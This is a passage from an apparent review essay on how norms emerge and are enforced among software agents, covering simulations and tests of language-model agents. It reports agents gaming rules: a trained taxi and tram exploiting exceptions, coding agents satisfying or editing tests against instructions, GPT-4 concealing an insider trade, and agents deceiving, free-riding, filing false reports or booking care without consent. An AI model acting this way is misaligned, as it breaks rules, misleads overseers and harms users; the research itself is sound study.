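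The original payoffs were also extreme. In one round, an agent could gain at most 3 by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. Galan and Izquierdo consider the smaller penalties more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who arrives late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about the lateness.

Galan and Izquierdo point out that nothing in the model determines how long a generation lasts. A company that updated its cars' software every week would get through 100 generations in about two years, so even the period that Axelrod studied could be long or short. This is a fair reply to the objection that real societies change too fast for the millionth generation to matter, but it also means that the model can't predict how long any real norm will last.

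Later researchers considered the game as a possible way to organise software. In *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) studied when norms emerge and collapse in the game, with systems that have no central authority in mind. In file-sharing networks, for example, each user gains by downloading without uploading.

### Conventions from random encounters

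In *Emergence of norms through social learning* (2007), Sandip Sen and Stéphane Airiau had agents learn from their own experience, whereas Axelrod's agents inherited their behaviour. Each agent repeatedly met a randomly chosen partner and played a simple game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. It learned from its payoffs, without a history of dealings with any particular partner. The whole population still settled on a single convention.

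This works because a small majority reinforces itself. If 55% of drivers keep left, keeping left avoids trouble in 55% of encounters and keeping right in only 45%. Keeping left therefore brings a higher average reward, and its advantage grows as learners switch to it. As at the one-lane bridge, nobody has to enforce the convention. The result would not extend to norms that an agent benefits from breaking, such as the one against stopping on the approach to the bridge.

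Franks and colleagues found in 2012 that a few agents with fixed strategies could determine which convention a large population adopted. A company with a large fleet of identical driverless cars could similarly influence how a city's drivers merge or give way, even without intending to set a norm.

People don't meet at random, and the shape of their network affects how conventions spread. If agents in a ring deal only with their neighbours, one stretch may settle on left and another on right, and only the agents at the boundary have any reason to change. A few links across the ring expose more agents to the other convention. In 2002, Jordi Delgado found that conventions emerged about as efficiently in networks with a few highly connected agents as in populations where everyone could meet everyone else. This fits the review of norm emergence, which found that short paths and well-connected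 agents help norms to spread. Highly connected agents do not guarantee agreement, however. Later experiments found that tightly knit groups could keep a convention of their own.

Drivers in a city meet many strangers, so their encounters are fairly close to random. A factory crew works with the same few people every day and may have customs that the next shift doesn't share. A robot that learned one shift's customs could therefore break another's.

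The learning programs in these studies were simple by today's standards, and some researchers have since replaced them with language models. The older experiments are still useful because their agents couldn't have learned the convention from human writing before the experiment began.

### Ways of responding to a violation

In Axelrod's game, the only possible response to a violation was a heavy penalty. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, tested milder ones in a simulated pandemic. Their 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, moved between home, a park, a café and a clinic. The norm prohibited agents with visible symptoms from being anywhere but home. The experiment compared five societies:

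| Society | Possible responses to a visibly ill agent in public |
|---|---|
| Primitive | None |
| Penalty | Force it into quarantine |
| Emote | Force it into quarantine, or express an emotion such as disapproval |
| Tell | Force it into quarantine, or tell it what sanction it risks |
| Hint | Force it into quarantine, or show coldness, from which it infers the risk of a sanction |

Tzeng and colleagues trained the agents for 100,000 steps and averaged the results over 20 runs. They adjusted how often agents communicated so that no society gained an advantage merely by receiving more information. Agents in the hint society established norms faster, received fewer sanctions and were more satisfied than agents in the other societies. Where few agents were vaccinated, they learned to isolate themselves, accepting a short-term loss to avoid a larger one.

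A hint works here because it warns an agent before the sanction arrives. However, the agents understood one another's signals and never lied. The experimenters also set the weight of a hint at 30% of a real sanction's and the weight of an explicit message at 50%. People often miss hints, and nobody knows how much weight a household robot would give a cold look. The society that used hints also kept forced quarantine as an option, so the experiment supports using mild responses alongside penalties but not in place of them.

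Some of the payoffs are hard to defend as realistic. An agent gained 1 for reaching its goal, lost 1 when forced into quarantine and lost 2 when it died, so death was only twice as bad as quarantine. Tzeng and colleagues say they were not trying to model contagion realistically. Their results are therefore better evidence of how quickly agents learn from different signals than of how a health authority should treat people who break isolation.

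### Giving way when it is unfair not to

A well-enforced norm can still be unfair. At the one-lane bridge, letting northbound vehicles go first saves time on average, but in heavy northbound traffic a southbound vehicle might wait for an hour. Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, designed agents that create norms and depart from them when the results become too unequal.

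When an agent foresees a conflict, it creates a neutral rule that permits the action leading to the conflict. Each time the situation recurs, the agent updates its estimates of the value of following and of violating the rule. The rule gradually becomes an obligation or a prohibition. Agents pass this experience on to newcomers with the same goals, so the norm survives as the group's members change.

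Once the norms have settled, the agents begin to take account of one another's costs, in a way that Mashayekhi and colleagues call guilt. The amount of guilt is:

guilt = *β* × (the other agent's cost − own cost − *c*), or 0 if this is negative

Here *β* is the agent's sensitivity to guilt, from 0 to 1, and *c* is the inequality it tolerates. Suppose a northbound car has waited 5 seconds and a southbound car 30, with *β* = 0.5 and *c* = 10. The northbound car's guilt is 0.5 × (30 − 5 − 10) = 7.5. Each time it goes first in this situation, it subtracts 7.5 from the value it places on going. If going is initially worth 20 and giving way 8, the value of going falls to 12.5 and then to 5, so the car gives way the third time.

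At a simulated traffic junction, these agents increased both the group's total benefit and the fairness of the outcomes, without a central authority deciding who went first. Mashayekhi and colleagues judged fairness by how well the worst-off agent did, a standard they took from the philosopher John Rawls.

The agents needed to know one another's costs, and they always shared their experience truthfully. On a real road, a taxi company could make its cars falsely claim to have waited an hour. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, people cooperated less with benevolent machines because they thought exploiting them was acceptable. Drivers might likewise exploit a car that felt guilty on their behalf, but the simulation included no people, so it did not test this.

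### Pointless rules as practice

Enforcement is a skill that learning agents need to acquire. Raphael Köster and colleagues tested how they acquire it in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). Their agents gathered berries in a small simulated world. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its harmful effects were delayed, so it was hard for an agent to work out which berry had caused them.

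Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished it. The punishment came sooner than the illness and was easier to connect with the berry. Köster and colleagues then made a harmless berry taboo as well. This rule protected nobody and removed a source of food, but it improved the group's results. The extra violations gave agents more practice at punishing, so they learned to do it sooner. Agents learned to comply only after others had learned to punish.

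The mechanism resembles the effect of the greater temptation in Axelrod's game, where frequent violations sustained enforcement. It may also explain why human groups have so many rules about dress and food that do no obvious good. But it would be a mistake to add pointless rules to a factory on this evidence, because engineers can program a robot to recognise violations from the start and workers already know how to object to them. The experiment also included a poisonous berry, so practising enforcement on a harmless one had a later benefit. In a group without any important rules, a pointless rule would probably only waste effort.

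### A taxi with arguing advisers

In the berry experiment, compliance depended on other agents' willingness to punish. An engineer can instead build norms into the learning process of a single machine. A reinforcement learning agent uses its rewards to learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation to collect the most reward over time.

Alcaraz combined three earlier designs. One was Neufeld's norm-guided agent, which tracks violations separately from reward but needs someone to supply all its norms. Another was Jiminy, a program that resolves disagreements between stakeholders but was not designed for agents that learn. The third was his own earlier framework, in which software judges an agent's actions while it trains. In the combined design, the taxi trains as follows:

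1. The taxi takes an action. Software then describes the result as a list of facts, for example that the taxi has stopped on the road, that it is in a city and that there are at least 10 free parking spaces within 40 metres.
2. Software advisers, each representing a stakeholder such as the taxi company or the police, use these facts to build arguments about whether a norm applies.
3. The program works out which arguments survive. An argument survives if nothing attacks it, or if other surviving arguments defeat everything that does. The norm itself counts as an argument. Here "this vehicle is a taxi" attacks the norm against stopping, but "there is parking nearby" defeats that attack, so the norm stands.
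4. If the norm stands and the taxi has not complied, the program records a violation.
5. The taxi updates two separate estimates for the action it took, one of future reward and one of future violations.
6. When it next chooses, it keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the one with the highest expected reward among them.

Alcaraz illustrates the last step with a taxi that has a customer nearby, a 50 km/h speed limit and a free parking space up ahead:

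| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h, since that earns more than the only other action without a violation.

A more tolerant version keeps any action whose expected violations are within a set margin of the minimum. With a margin of 0.3, it would allow a 20% chance of one violation for a higher reward. The margin also helps when two estimates differ only because training is not quite finished.

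The taxi needs the advisers only during training. A company can then remove them, which keeps the taxi's reasoning private, and reconnect them after an accident to help investigators. An operator can switch some norms on or off, but nobody can add a new norm without retraining the taxi, because it has never learned what that norm requires. This is a serious limitation if we want agents to reason about norms mainly because they will meet unfamiliar ones.

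### How the taxi performed

The test world was a grid of 100 squares containing roads, pavements and walls. The taxi had to pick up a passenger and deliver them to a building for a reward of 100, with small deductions for time. Three norms prohibited driving on the pavement, driving fast and stopping on the road, though the last two had exceptions. One passenger was waiting on the road and another at a parking spot, where a pickup earned 5 less. Alcaraz trained the taxi for two million steps, which took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and then observed its learned behaviour in a separate run.

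In the basic version, the taxi scored 77 out of a possible 79 without breaking a norm. It lost the other 2 points because it could not tell exactly when morning would end and its service would begin. A second version added a reward for the pickup and gave no penalty for time before the pickup. There the taxi scored the maximum of 140.5, again without a violation. The taxi also learned to cope when the program randomly reinstated the speed norm despite an exception.

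A final version offered a shortcut across one square of pavement. The strict taxi kept to the road, while the tolerant one took the shortcut, which earned it more but committed one violation. An engineer can therefore choose how strict the taxi should be, but someone still has to decide how many violations are acceptable.

These results show that the design can work, but not that it is better than the alternatives. Alcaraz compared only his own strict and tolerant versions. Observing a separate run also doesn't show how often training would fail if repeated. Galan and Izquierdo needed 1,000 runs to answer that kind of question.

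### Waiting until the rule no longer applies

The taxi earned a perfect score of 140.5 without breaking any norm, but it had learned to delay picking up its passenger until evening because an exception then allowed it to drive fast. A real passenger would have had to wait until then.

This is norm avoidance, and people do it too. Alcaraz mentions the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which some attributed to people wanting a permitted reason to go out. His clearest machine example is a driverless tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. The tram waits at a stop to collect more passengers, becomes late, and then speeds. Each step is permitted, but the exception was meant for trams with unavoidable delays.

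A program that counts violations can't detect this, because an exception suspends the norm. Alcaraz therefore distinguishes violations from non-compliance. A tram that speeds when it is late does not comply with the speed limit, but it commits no violation. He holds an agent responsible for the exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. A tram that lingers at a stop is responsible for being late, but a tram delayed by a blocked track is not.

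He tested three remedies on six miniature problems. All of them put avoiding violations first, and they differ in what comes next:

| Agent | What it considers after violations | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only (no remedy) | It ignores norms and maximises reward | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | Avoid non-compliance under exceptions it caused, then maximise reward | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | As Lex, but before reward, reach its goals and then comply as far as possible | 5 of 6 |
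| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but excuse an exception it caused while legitimately pursuing another goal | 6 of 6 |

All three remedies made the tram leave on time. Lex failed when an obstacle blocked a car's road and a longer detour was available. The car drove along the pavement because it had not caused the obstruction and the detour earned less. Lex-C took the detour, but it was too strict in a problem about household energy. The household could buy from the national grid only if it used less than its ideal share of a common supply. It used less to help its neighbours, but Lex-C prevented it from buying energy afterwards. Lex-O allowed the purchase because the household had a genuine reason to save.

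The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Alcaraz devised both the remedies and the problems, and the problems have only a handful of possible states and no randomness. He also decided which choices were correct, and he acknowledges that someone who disagrees about the household might prefer Lex-C. The reward-only agent is a weak comparison because it ignores norms. The taxi's original design, which ranks avoiding violations above reward and still learned to wait for evening, would have been a more informative one.

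The remedies also cover only a single agent. Two trams could take turns delaying each other, so that each had an exception it had not caused. Alcaraz leaves this kind of collusion to future research.

### From a grid to a street

The experiments leave out the stage at which several of Waymo's failures occurred. Alcaraz's taxi receives a correct description of its surroundings, so it never mistakes a closed lane for an open one or a school bus for an ordinary one. His program is also given every norm and exception in advance. He proposes a separate algorithm that learns exceptions from records of behaviour, but someone still has to supply the norm.

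The learning experiments are more relevant to conflicts between norms, though the simplest version of Alcaraz's design would not have solved the school bus problem. If a waiting car is obstructing the bus, staying breaks one norm and leaving breaks another. The simple version counts each as one violation, so the choice depends on the reward, and a car rewarded for short journeys would drive on. To prevent this, an adviser would have to argue that one of the norms did not apply, or the designer would have to rank them, which Alcaraz says is possible. Even with learning, someone has to decide that children getting off a bus matter more than the bus's timetable.

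The right payoffs are also hard to find outside a simulation. Dividing two payoffs by ten made the norm in Axelrod's metanorms game collapse much sooner, and nobody can measure how much a disapproving look bothers a driver to within a factor of ten. People may also have motives that the agents lack. Galan and Izquierdo cite research suggesting that people enjoy punishing wrongdoers, whereas Axelrod's agents punish only to avoid being punished themselves. Predicting what would happen on a particular street would therefore require evidence from that street.

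During its two million training steps, the taxi chose at least 10% of its actions at random and broke norms to learn what counted as a violation. A company could not allow this among pedestrians, so it would have to train its cars in a simulator that reproduced how people react. The cars could then learn to exploit any mistake in the simulator, as the taxi exploited free waiting time.

Warehouses and factories are closer to the experimental conditions. Their floors often have marked lanes and restricted zones, sensors can report where each robot is, and the written rules seldom change. Engineers could test whether a robot there makes itself late on purpose so it can use an emergency speed. The informal norms of a workbench are harder to label. A robot trained this way could learn to stay out of a worker's zone, but it would learn not to hurry her only if someone found a way to record hurrying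 as a violation.

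## Tests of language-model agents on social norms

Alcaraz's taxi could follow its three norms because someone had written them down, with their exceptions, before training began. Researchers turned to language models largely to avoid writing norms by hand. Hand-written rules cover only the situations their writer thought of, and agents that rely on them usually work in one narrow setting. A language model learns from a huge amount of text in which people describe, excuse and complain about one another's behaviour, so it can often give sensible answers about situations no engineer foresaw.

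Delphi, an early system, took a one-sentence description of a situation and returned a verdict such as "rude", "expected" or "wrong". It had no information about the surrounding circumstances, so a later version generated questions about them before returning a verdict.

### Three abilities

Savarimuthu and colleagues proposed in 2024 to build language models into agents that discover norms, reason about them and conform to them. To discover norms, the agent would ask a general model what people expect in its setting. Extra training on examples could teach the model the norms of a particular culture or workplace, but not how those norms change later. The agent would therefore also learn from events such as being told off, and store new norms in a separate memory to avoid retraining the model each time.

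The agent would reason about norms by describing its situation to the model and asking which norms apply. It would then conform by choosing from actions that fit those norms. Software would still have to translate the model's sentences into robot movements. The agent could apply familiar norms quickly from memory, much as people greet one another without thinking, and consult the model only about unfamiliar ones.

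Their imagined childcare robot, Rosie, which a toddler asks for a large pair of scissors, needs three abilities that tests often merge:

| Ability | What Rosie has to do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a norm | State that small children should not handle large scissors | Ask which norms hold in a setting |
| Judging a case | Recognise that fetching these scissors for this child would break the norm | Describe some events and ask whether they broke a norm |
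| Keeping a norm | Leave the scissors where they are and still help the child cut the paper | Give the agent a goal and check what it does |

A test of the third ability also has to measure task performance, as *NormGym* did, because an agent that never fetches anything would follow the norm but be useless.

### Judging household stories

*Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study of the second ability. A program generated 80 stories about a couple and their two young children. Each listed 6 to 30 events, such as someone entering the study, moving a tomato to a crate or hearing the phone ring. The models had to determine whether the family had broken each of ten norms. One prohibited entering an occupied bathroom, and another required the family to keep all fruit and vegetables except bananas in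 the refrigerator.

Three people judged each story, and the majority's answer counted as correct. The nine judges were all computer science students or recent graduates. They agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Share of correct answers | ChatGPT-4 | Mixtral | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten norms | 86.0% | 81.0% | 58.0% |
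| Five prohibitions | 90.3% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| Five obligations | 82.5% | 73.8% | 47.8% |
| The refrigerator norm alone | 62.5% | 28.8% | 21.3% |

The overall scores overstate how well the models detected violations. ChatGPT-4 missed 51% of the violations that people found, though it wrongly reported violations in only 4% of the other cases. Together with its overall score, these rates imply that only about 21% of the 800 cases were violations. A program that always answered "no violation" would therefore have scored about 79%, far above Llama 2 and only seven points below ChatGPT-4. Some of the misses may have been "cannot be determined" answers, which the researchers counted as "no violation".

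In early trials, the models also made mistakes about where people were or answered as if others were in the house, so He and colleagues had to state in the prompt that everyone began in the living room, nobody else was there and nothing happened unless the story mentioned it. A household robot would have to establish such facts from its own sensors.

### What newer models get wrong

Language models have improved greatly since then, so the 2024 scores are out of date. The newer tests show which problems have persisted, but they use different tasks and so don't measure how much better today's models would do on the household stories.

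Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models follow the logic of obligation and permission. Their 1,120 problems include the inference from "it is obligatory to answer your question" to "it is permitted to answer your question". If that inference holds, an answer that isn't permitted can't be obligatory. Even the best models were often inconsistent on such basic inferences. The models had particular trouble with negation and, like people, tended to reason worse when the content contradicted common sense, as in "it is not obligatory to care for your children".

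Some of these errors may reflect ordinary English. One problem goes from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health". This step is valid in standard deontic logic, but "can choose to" suggests that neglecting your health would be fine too. The step from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie" is also valid, though most people would reject it. Ozeki and colleagues included it to see whether models follow the logic or human intuition. Inconsistency is more worrying than a departure from standard logic, because a monitor that gives opposite verdicts on two wordings of the same question is unreliable whichever verdict is right.

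*Cultural Compass* (2026) describes a test of whether models violate norms in conversation, with 40 prompts for each norm. Some prompts are designed to get the model to break a norm about how an AI should treat its user. Others are designed to get it to mislead the user about norms between people, for example by encouraging a violation. The test also includes prompts where the norm does not apply, to help identify methods that report violations where there are none. A second language model judges the responses, so its mistakes affect the results.

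An agent may also be unaware of a norm because of how its employer has divided the work. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) reports experiments in which several agents worked together, but each had only its own department's policies. All eight leading models broke policies, at rates from 14% to 98%. The violations were concentrated where data passed between departments. For example, a marketing agent might send out a list of patients received from a clinic whose rules it had never seen. Agents also combined harmless pieces of data to infer something sensitive, in 15% to 85% of cases depending on the model.

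These agents lacked the relevant norm, unlike the driverless cars whose breaches have a well-documented cause. Better models help, since the strongest often avoided violations by being cautious, but even they could not reliably detect a rule that was invisible to them.

### Keeping a norm while pursuing a goal

*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients in long tasks such as arranging care and releasing medical records. A playbook tells the agents when they need consent. They read it in 76% of runs, but often broke its consent rules even after reading it. Some booked care without the patient's permission, and others submitted a release of records before confirming what the patient was willing to share and with whom.

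In seven of the hardest scenarios, agents achieved every required outcome in 52 runs, but none of those runs passed the strict test, which also counts rule breaches. Each scenario contained one permission that almost every agent missed.

The agents' breaches look more like losing track of a norm than like the trade-off between gains and sanctions that Sifakis describes. The agents do not seem to have broken rules to save effort, since among runs that achieved the outcomes, those with a breach took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those without. The first breach typically came 42% of the way through a run, so last-minute haste doesn't explain the breaches either. Part of the difference in length arises because some scenarios are harder, and when the same model attempted the same scenario, the run with a breach was only six steps longer on average. A longer run also offers more chances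 to break a rule.

Other breaches come from unclear instructions. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), researchers asked agents to write code to a specification and said they would accept it once it passed all the tests. The tests contradicted the specification, and the instruction did not say which took priority. In the cases that the researchers later repeated with a clarified instruction, five models had initially cheated 88% of the time by satisfying the tests. With the clarification, the rate fell to 0%, even under pressure.

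One of the five, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave as its reason, "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them." In another case it modified the tests despite being told not to, reasoning that the ban was meant for normal cases and this test had a bug. A driver who crosses a solid line to get round a broken-down van reasons in much the same way, but is relying on an exception that other people accept, whereas the agent had made up its own.

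Clear prohibitions have not always stopped agents from breaking rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) recounts an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure from its manager, made an illegal insider trade and then concealed its reasoning. Strong prohibitions made the deception rarer but did not eliminate it. *PAVE* (2026) describes an even earlier test in 134 text adventure games, where agents deceived and harmed other characters whenever this raised their score. Both tests used old models, but the OpenAI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026 were recent. The difference from the coding experiment may be due to the temptation as much as to the model, since the coding agents could follow the clarified rule and still finish their work.

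### Societies of language-model agents

In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) placed ten agents in a simulated café for two days. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the agents' conversations, plans and actions. Some agents liked to smoke in public or speak loudly, and others objected. Three agents were norm entrepreneurs, who began with their own norms and tried to persuade the rest. All three opposed smoking indoors and noise in public, but only two favoured tipping.

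An agent could pick up a norm from a conversation or by watching others. Before adopting it, the agent checked that the norm matched what it had heard or seen, did not repeat or contradict a norm it already held, and was correctly labelled as either a common practice or a rule about what people ought to do. It then considered its adopted norms when planning and acting.

In all five runs, every agent had adopted and was following the norms against indoor smoking and noise by the end of the second day, and conflicts had almost disappeared. Tipping took longer but also became a norm each time. An agent called Carlos smoked in the café twice on the first morning, and a different agent objected each time. He adopted the norm within minutes of the second objection and reminded another smoker of it the next day.

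Thirty people reviewed samples of the agents' output and rated the system 5.63 out of 7 on average. They were least impressed by how the agents learned from observation, because the agents sometimes repeated a thought without drawing a norm from it.

It is hard to tell how much of this was emergence. The underlying models had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about smoking bans, and no entrepreneur argued for smoking. Tipping is a better test because the agents were evenly divided at the start, although two of the three entrepreneurs supported it. Five runs are also very few. If tipping took hold in only 55% of runs, five successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. But each run, which simulated two days in the café, took about a week and cost more than $500, far more than simulating a million generations of Axelrod's game.

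Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used conventions that carry no meaning, which gives knowledge from training less chance to affect the results. Two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each chose one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters and was not told that it belonged to a group.

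The researchers tested three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one model per population. Every population settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for all but the oldest model. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The result extends Sen and Airiau's 2007 finding from much simpler learning programs to language models.

If the letters were interchangeable, each should have won about equally often, but some won far more than others. In some cases, individual agents already had a preference. With the whole alphabet available, populations always chose "A" because most agents picked it first. But a collective bias also appeared where single agents had none. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only between Q and M, their first choices were close to even, yet the population came to favour M:

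- An agent that failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time.
- An agent that failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time.

This asymmetry gives M an advantage that grows with each round, and testing an agent's first choice would not reveal it. A company that checked one copy of its assistant for bias could therefore still fail to predict how thousands of copies behave together.

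Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn a convention. The number needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which letter had been established. Laboratory experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter even without these agents.

A convention about letters is very different from the norms of a café, because nobody has a reason to break it. All the agents in a population also ran on the same model, and the prompt asked each agent to predict a player's next move as if the agent were watching the game.

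### When agents enforce norms on one another

A norm needs some enforcement if agents gain by breaking it. *PAVE* describes a 2025 experiment in which agents could join an institution that punished free-riders or one that did not. Agents running on GPT-4o chose the institution with punishment and cooperated. Agents running on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, consistently chose the one without punishment and exploited it.

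Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report one another. They simulated companies' agents competing for attention on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing crews sharing a lake. Half the agents were ordinary. In one version, the other half came from a model the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these settings. At first, any report removed the accused agent from the game.

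The badly trained agents broke more norms, despite instructions to comply. In the social media and chatbot settings, they also filed false reports against competitors, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. On the lake, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to self-interest, since a marketing agent benefits from removing any competitor, while a fishing crew gains most from removing those who overfish.

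They then had the system track each agent's reliability and lower it more steeply after each further false report. The best version removed bad agents as successfully as the original while wrongly removing half as many good ones, though no version was best in every setting. An AI judge decided what counted as a violation. It agreed with a more expensive judge in 81% to 89% of cases and tended to miss violations, so the true violation rates were probably higher.

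### Proposals for agents at work

Some researchers want to use normative systems in ordinary workplaces. In *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025) imagine a software team in 2035 with a few people and up to hundreds of agents. Each norm would specify who owes what to whom and under what condition. For example, the testing agent must check a feature for privacy leaks once the coding agent has finished it.

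In Dam and colleagues' design, an agent would check its goals, then its plans, then its actions against the team's norms. It would reject a plan that stored passwords in the code, and if it accidentally logged users' addresses, it would notice and delete them. Dam and colleagues have built the core of the individual agents but not the team's norms, so no test yet shows whether this works.

Johnson (2026), in *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems*, built and tested a system that notifies agents about texts in a shared knowledge base. Agents choose a topic to follow, but some texts carry restrictions, such as a ban on use in marketing. In a test with 1,000 artificial texts and 50 agents, a system that matched texts by topic alone sent 158 notifications, 78 of which broke a restriction. With five yes-or-no checks added, it sent only the 80 permitted ones.

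Johnson worked out the right answers from the same rules the software uses, so the perfect score shows that the software applies those rules correctly, but not that the rules are good. The system also accepts each agent's stated purpose without checking it, so a marketing agent that claimed a different purpose could get past the ban.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) reports by far the largest test, with 87,480 simulated runs, but its agents learned by trial and error and did not use language models. The system it tests records the agents' interactions, detects harmful patterns, works out which agents are responsible and adjusts their rewards or behaviour. It reduced the share of compromised interactions in 96% of the settings, typically by about 12%, which would lower a share of 20% to nearly 18%.

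### Is the older research still needed?

In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) complains that people who talk about "agentic AI" are reinventing existing ideas. He says the term usually describes what researchers have called an intelligent agent since the mid-1990s, and "multiagentic" describes a multi-agent system. In his view, developers who start afresh overlook decades of work on communication, negotiation, trust, reputation and norms. Botti has a stake in this argument because he has published on normative multi-agent systems. He wants developers to combine language models with the older methods.

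Symbolic norms also have critics. He et al. point out that the field never agreed on a notation, which makes it hard for one group to build on another's results. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) describes symbolic deontic logic as plagued by paradoxes and hard to adapt to real situations, though it presents normative multi-agent systems as an improvement. He et al. planned to compare language models with logic-based methods, and did not conclude that symbolic norms are no longer needed.

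The best evidence for that view is that models can follow norms stated in plain language. Clarifying one instruction stopped five models from cheating. In *NormGym*, GPT-5.6 Sol usually completed its task and followed an unfamiliar norm when told about it. Neither result required translating the norms into logic. A symbolic system would need a rule about blades, ages and supervision to handle Rosie's scissors, and it might need another if the next request were for glue.

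The best evidence for the older methods is that agents can read a norm and still break it, as the patients' agents did with a consent rule written in plain language. A simple program could have blocked every release of records until it found the patient's consent on file. Such blocking is called regimentation, and Johnson's filter does much the same for restricted texts. Regimentation works only where software can check the condition, so it would be little use for deciding whether a message is too private to read aloud.

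Developers may be repeating older research without losing much. Botti's examples of such research include FIPA's communication standards, which never became widely used on the open web. Ye and Steinhardt cite Axelrod on peer punishment, but they argue that classical incentive theory assumes rational agents with stable preferences, while a language model's behaviour changes with its training and prompt. A larger fine may deter an agent that weighs fines against gains, but it won't deter one that has lost track of the rule.

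Language models are better at recognising norms that nobody has formalised, and explicit rules are better at enforcing norms whose conditions a program can check. Dam and colleagues want to use both. For example, if a team leader promises to review some code within 24 hours, a language model would turn the promise into a formal commitment with a deadline, and ordinary software would track it. The system would still depend on an accurate translation, because the software would enforce whatever deadline the model recorded.
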